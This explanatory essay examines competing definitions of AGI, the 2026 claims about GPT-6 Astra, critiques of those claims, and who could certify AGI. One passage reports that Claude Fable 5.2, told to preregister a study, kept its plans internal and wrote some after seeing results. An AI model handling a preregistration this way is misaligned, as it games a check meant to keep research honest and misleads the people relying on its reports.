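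To apply this idea to a language model, testers could invent several kinds of task after its training ends and keep even the format secret. They would then compare the model's first-attempt scores with its scores on familiar tasks that unpractised people find equally hard. A large drop would suggest that the familiar scores depended on practice. To check this, the testers could train a copy of the model on some of the new kinds of task and see whether it improved on the rest. If only the practised kinds improved, that would be evidence of achievement.

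ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a test when it was new. But it penalized extra moves, so the models' low scores at the time don't show how much of their difficulty came from novelty.

### Whether AGI requires a general factor

A definition of AGI based on capability doesn't need a general factor. If AGI means that one system can do the range of mental tasks people can, including learning new ones, testers can check this by giving the system a fair sample of those tasks. A system that passed would qualify even if its abilities were unrelated. The distinction between intelligence and achievement matters more, because a system that does well only on practised tasks would fail the requirement to learn new ones.

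A strong general factor would still let testers predict a new model's results on many tasks from its results on a few, as long as the model resembled those already studied. The weights in a total score would also affect rankings less, because the same models would lead on most tests. But a high total wouldn't show that a model had reached the minimum in every ability.

Without a general factor, a single AGI score would depend on how much weight each ability was given, just as a consumer price index depends on how much of each product statisticians put in the basket. The score wouldn't measure a single underlying quantity, so an AGI claim would have to rest on the separate scores.

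## Judging a claim that AGI has been reached

To check a claim that a system is AGI, other people need to know what the claimant means by AGI, which system they are talking about and what result would have counted against them. A claimant who wanted to satisfy reviewers would do six things:

1. Name a definition that states the abilities, the people in the comparison and the result that counts as AGI.
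2. Identify the exact system, including the model version, reasoning setting, harness, tools and memory, and use that setup for every test.
3. Publish the tests, scoring rules and pass mark before the first run. If the questions have to stay secret, testers can publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone who sees the questions later can check that nobody changed them.
4. Have people outside the company run the tests and decide which runs count.
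5. Report every score with its margin of error, including the failures.
6. Submit the plan, the data and the conclusion for peer review.

Choosing the tests beforehand matters more when there are many to choose from. Suppose a system that isn't AGI has an independent 20% chance of passing each of ten proposed tests. It has an 89% chance of passing at least one, so a supporter who picks the test afterwards can usually find one that it passed. A critic who picks afterwards has a similar advantage, since almost any system will fail some test.

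### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing. Brockman then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes these remarks, along with a recent comment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

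Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was more definite, writing on X three days after the launch that "AGI has arrived." The post also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier version that gave the number as 300,000. According to TechSpot, this was Huang's second announcement of AGI that year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Fortune also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly has one, which is a good reason to ask him for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

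Neither man named a definition, so the claim fails at the first step. It also has problems with the later steps, because some of the most impressive evidence comes from a different system. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

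Nobody had published a pass mark either. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which differs from both of Astra's scores on version 1.1. A supporter or a critic could therefore choose the version as well as the scoring rule.

People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about a system however capable it becomes. Huxiu is therefore unconvincing when it argues that a real AGI would end the disagreement, so the continuing disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived.

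### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI research, published its comparison a week after the launch. It compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, but didn't run any tests of its own on Astra.

The results include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working through a text command line), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions, with tools allowed) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automating office processes). The benchmarks cover a wide range of work, but they are mostly for comparing models, and none includes a rule for deciding what is AGI.

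Astra had no results on several of the proposed tests. For two of them, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. The Society's list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test and the test in which a robot enrols at a university. Astra couldn't take either of these without a body.

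Evidence from an earlier model is a weak substitute for testing the new one. Astra could probably pass the imitation game, but GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on the instructions it was given, so a tester would have to try Astra with more than one set of instructions.

The verdict on Astra under the main definitions looks like this:

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | Much earlier language models could already attempt almost any task put to them in words |
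| Sufficient breadth and depth (Chen and colleagues) | Met, by their reasoning | They made the claim for earlier models, and their standard has no exact threshold |
| Turing test | Untested | Only earlier GPT models have results |
| OpenAI's charter | Untested | No published test compares Astra with people across most paid work |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | The benchmark it requires doesn't exist |
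| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Untested | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no pass mark |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Untested | Astra was efficient enough in ARC-AGI-3's games, but these cover few human skills |
| 100% in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | Published scores stop at GPT-5, with 57% |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | No published profile, and no pass mark |
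| Rediscovering general relativity (Hassabis) | Untested | A model that has read modern physics can't take the test |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met, in Marcus's estimate | He thought Astra might manage one or two |

The two definitions that Astra meets don't support the claim that AGI arrived in September, because earlier models had met them too. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas thinks language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to an open-ended range of other tasks.

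If a requirement is untested, Astra could either pass or fail it. We'd need to know how people do on the AutomationBench tasks before using Astra's seemingly low score of 41.4% to judge the charter's requirement to "outperform humans". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction would be easy to check. One well-documented failure might be enough to rule out AGI under a definition that requires every ability, but not under one that requires most of them.

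Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same magazine that she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a definition is a reason to withhold judgment rather than to conclude that Astra isn't AGI.

Lowering the standard for AGI also makes a claim to have reached it easier to defend. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes a first stage of AGI in which a system works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Astra may well do that, but working in one domain doesn't make a system general in the sense that most researchers mean.

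### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The tasks are:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
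- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges will decide. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

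To pass, a system can fail no more than two tasks. Three of the tasks call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so it must succeed at one or more of these. Hardly anyone could do that, so failing the test is weak evidence that a system falls short of an ordinary adult.

The bet's wording is also looser because it refers to "AI systems", so different programs could perhaps share the tasks, whereas a claim of AGI concerns one system. Marcus's separate forecast for 2025, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, was that no *single* system would solve more than four.

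Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* ("Jensen Huang says OpenAI's Astra marks the arrival") reports that Marcus published his estimate that Astra might meet one or two of the criteria on the same day as Huang's post. The estimate was one person's judgement, and he has a small stake in it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its help with the Navier–Stokes proof suggest that it may come closest to meeting the video game and mathematics criteria. But ARC-AGI-3 tests simple grid games, while the criterion requires "almost any" video game, and a panel would need to see Astra translate many proofs.

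### The claim in *Nature*

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, *Nature* published a more careful argument that AGI has arrived. It was an invited comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

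Johnson, writing for the University of California, says they look for three increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal in an academic olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be necessary for AGI because few humans reach it.

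Chen and colleagues also argue that people hold machines to an unfair standard. We don't require people to be free of errors or good at everything to count as intelligent, and we judge them by what they say and do without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one.

Unlike Brockman and Huang, they state a standard and respond to objections. But their essay isn't a test, because they chose the evidence when many of the results were already known and didn't measure how a sample of people would do on the same tasks. Someone who thinks long-term memory is essential could accept all their evidence and still reject the conclusion.

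In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without assuming intelligence. To establish AGI, we would need behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

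That standard seems impossible to meet. Every machine's behaviour results from its mechanism, so a future system could do everything a person can and still fail. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't tell us which problems it can solve, which is what a capability-based definition is about.

In the longer version of their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often gave the same ratings. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models stayed confident.

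The researchers conclude that similar behaviour is no evidence about whether a system has the processes needed for general intelligence. This goes too far, because they found the difference by measuring confidence, which is also behaviour. Their experiment is a good reason to use tests that measure more than the final answer.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin may have given the best reply, in a comment on Daily Nous' blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He starts with an old thought experiment about a table that lists a suitable response to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test without being intelligent. As Maudlin acknowledges, it would also be larger than the visible universe, so it isn't a realistic account of how language models work.

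His other argument, which doesn't depend on the table, is that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything else we know about who or what produced it. We can usually recognise real fruit in a shop at a glance, but a glance wouldn't be enough if we knew that people had spent years making convincing imitations. Likewise, a good exam answer from a person without a phone supports conclusions that the same answer from a machine may not. This is the problem of measurement invariance, and testers can address it by checking whether a machine's scores predict its behaviour elsewhere as well as a person's do.

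Another philosopher, Daniel Story, points out in the same discussion that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks, then dismiss the demand that an AI have a body as a bias towards humans. They could avoid this inconsistency by limiting their definition to tasks that don't require physical skill, as Morris and colleagues do.

### A framework for judging definitions

In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposed a set of questions to help governments and others decide whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle a public claim. The paper uses design science, a method for developing and evaluating tools that solve practical problems, and the questions are its tool.

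It gives each definition a high, partial or low mark on five criteria:

- **Testability:** could competent people apply the definition and agree on the outcome?
- **Generality:** does it require breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions?
- **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system has to set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- **Comparison:** does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
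- **Stability:** can people still interpret old results after a revision, and do changes apply only to future tests?

A sixth part is an unscored audit that records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The framework gives no total score, because a total would hide the differences it is meant to reveal.

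| Kind of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological battery (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
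| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Refusing to set a threshold | Low | – | – | – | – |

The paper then applies the framework to a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only the first kind of definition could support this claim, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The economic definition is inconclusive without evidence that AI could replace most workers, and the next three don't support the claim.

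These verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is out of date. One reason for rejecting the claim was a low competition score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which the best models now score close to the maximum. The other main reason, the models' lack of long-term memory, may still hold.

Two of the marks for testability also seem too high. Graders who use the psychological battery may reach different totals. ARC-AGI-3 is a precise test, but a full score doesn't establish that a system meets the test's underlying definition of AGI.

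The paper acknowledges that its evaluation is "a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation". One person selected the definitions, marked them and chose the example. Nobody has checked whether independent markers would agree, and no institution has tried the framework. The author also discloses a professional interest in seeing it adopted. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist, especially the audit, because technical papers seldom examine who would profit from the verdict.

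### An informal verdict on a newer model

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several large projects and judged the results himself. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

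Some of the work was impressive. Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console. Fable worked out how to control the device without any public instructions that he knew of, then wrote six games. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were considering, using public agendas from 201 cities and counties. The plan would have impressed him if a team of his students had written it. However, he stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

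The weaknesses were mostly in judgement. Fable's first version of a website based on a famously hard literature course was accurate but dull, and a later attempt was childish. It could fix such problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out. Its economics paper grew to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had told it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the plan before seeing the results. But Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some after earlier results had come in.

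These failures would be hard to find with short questions that have one right answer. They suggest that testers should measure whether a model detects faults in its own long projects, which is an example of metacognition, an item on Burnell and colleagues' list.

But the trials are weak evidence for or against AGI. Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of them alone and didn't give them to human experts. He also says it was sometimes hard to tell a fault in the model from a difference in taste or an unclear request. Another reviewer could judge the same work differently and leave out the "almost".

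### Who could certify AGI

Whoever certifies AGI needs enough independence to give an unwelcome verdict and enough access to test the system properly. These requirements can conflict, because the developer controls access.

| Certifier | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Low, since it can gain or lose from the verdict | Complete |
| A panel set up by contract | Depends on who appoints and pays its members | Good if the contract provides it, but the evidence may stay confidential |
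| A scientific society | Fairly high, though members may favour their own theories or tests | Often limited to public products and published results |
| A standards body | Mixed, since companies often send staff to its committees | Little of its own, because it usually writes procedures for others to follow |
| A government institute | Independent of the developer's profits, but not of national politics | Potentially good, through law or an agreement |

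Independence and access aren't enough without a criterion, which was missing from the announcement of OpenAI and Microsoft's expert panel.

No single certifier in the table is ideal, so dividing the work would be better. A standards body or scientific society could publish the definition and pass mark after consulting people outside the industry. A government institute or independent laboratory could then run the tests. The developer would supply the system and explain how it works, but would not choose the questions or decide which results to release.

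Before they begin, the testers should secure the right to publish a negative result, payment that doesn't depend on the verdict, and continued access to the same model version so that others can repeat the work. The certificate should cover only that version and its tools.

### What has passed review and what others have repeated

The best-known proposals differ in how much outside checking they have had.

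| Proposal | Publication | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | The journal *Mind*, 1950 | Different teams have run versions in English and Finnish |
| Universal intelligence | The journal *Minds and Machines*, 2007 | Impossible to run in full |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test | The journal *Artificial Intelligence*, 2010 | None found; the 2011 trial involved the inventors |
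| Levels of AGI | A peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, 2024 | No complete test to run |
| Battery of ten abilities | Preprint | None found |
| Ten faculties | Google DeepMind report | None found |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize report | Outsiders can repeat the public games, but not the private ones |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Newsletter | No verdict from the panel |
| Design-science framework | Preprint | None found |

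Few entries in this list have both peer review and a usable test. Universal intelligence and Levels of AGI have been peer-reviewed, but neither gives testers a complete procedure. ARC-AGI-3 and the battery of ten abilities can produce a score, but no peer-reviewed version of either has been found. The imitation game was published in a journal and has been tried repeatedly, but it mainly measures whether a machine can seem human.

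The *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues is a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper, as the philosopher Martin Peterson points out on Daily Nous. Its argument still deserves consideration, but citing the article as an experimental result would be a mistake.

A claimant could get a much stronger review by submitting a registered report. A journal's reviewers examine the question, the methods and the planned analysis before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees in principle to publish the paper whatever the result. For AGI, the reviewers could object to a missing ability or too low a pass mark while the researchers could still change the test. A second team could then run the agreed procedure with new questions of the same kind.
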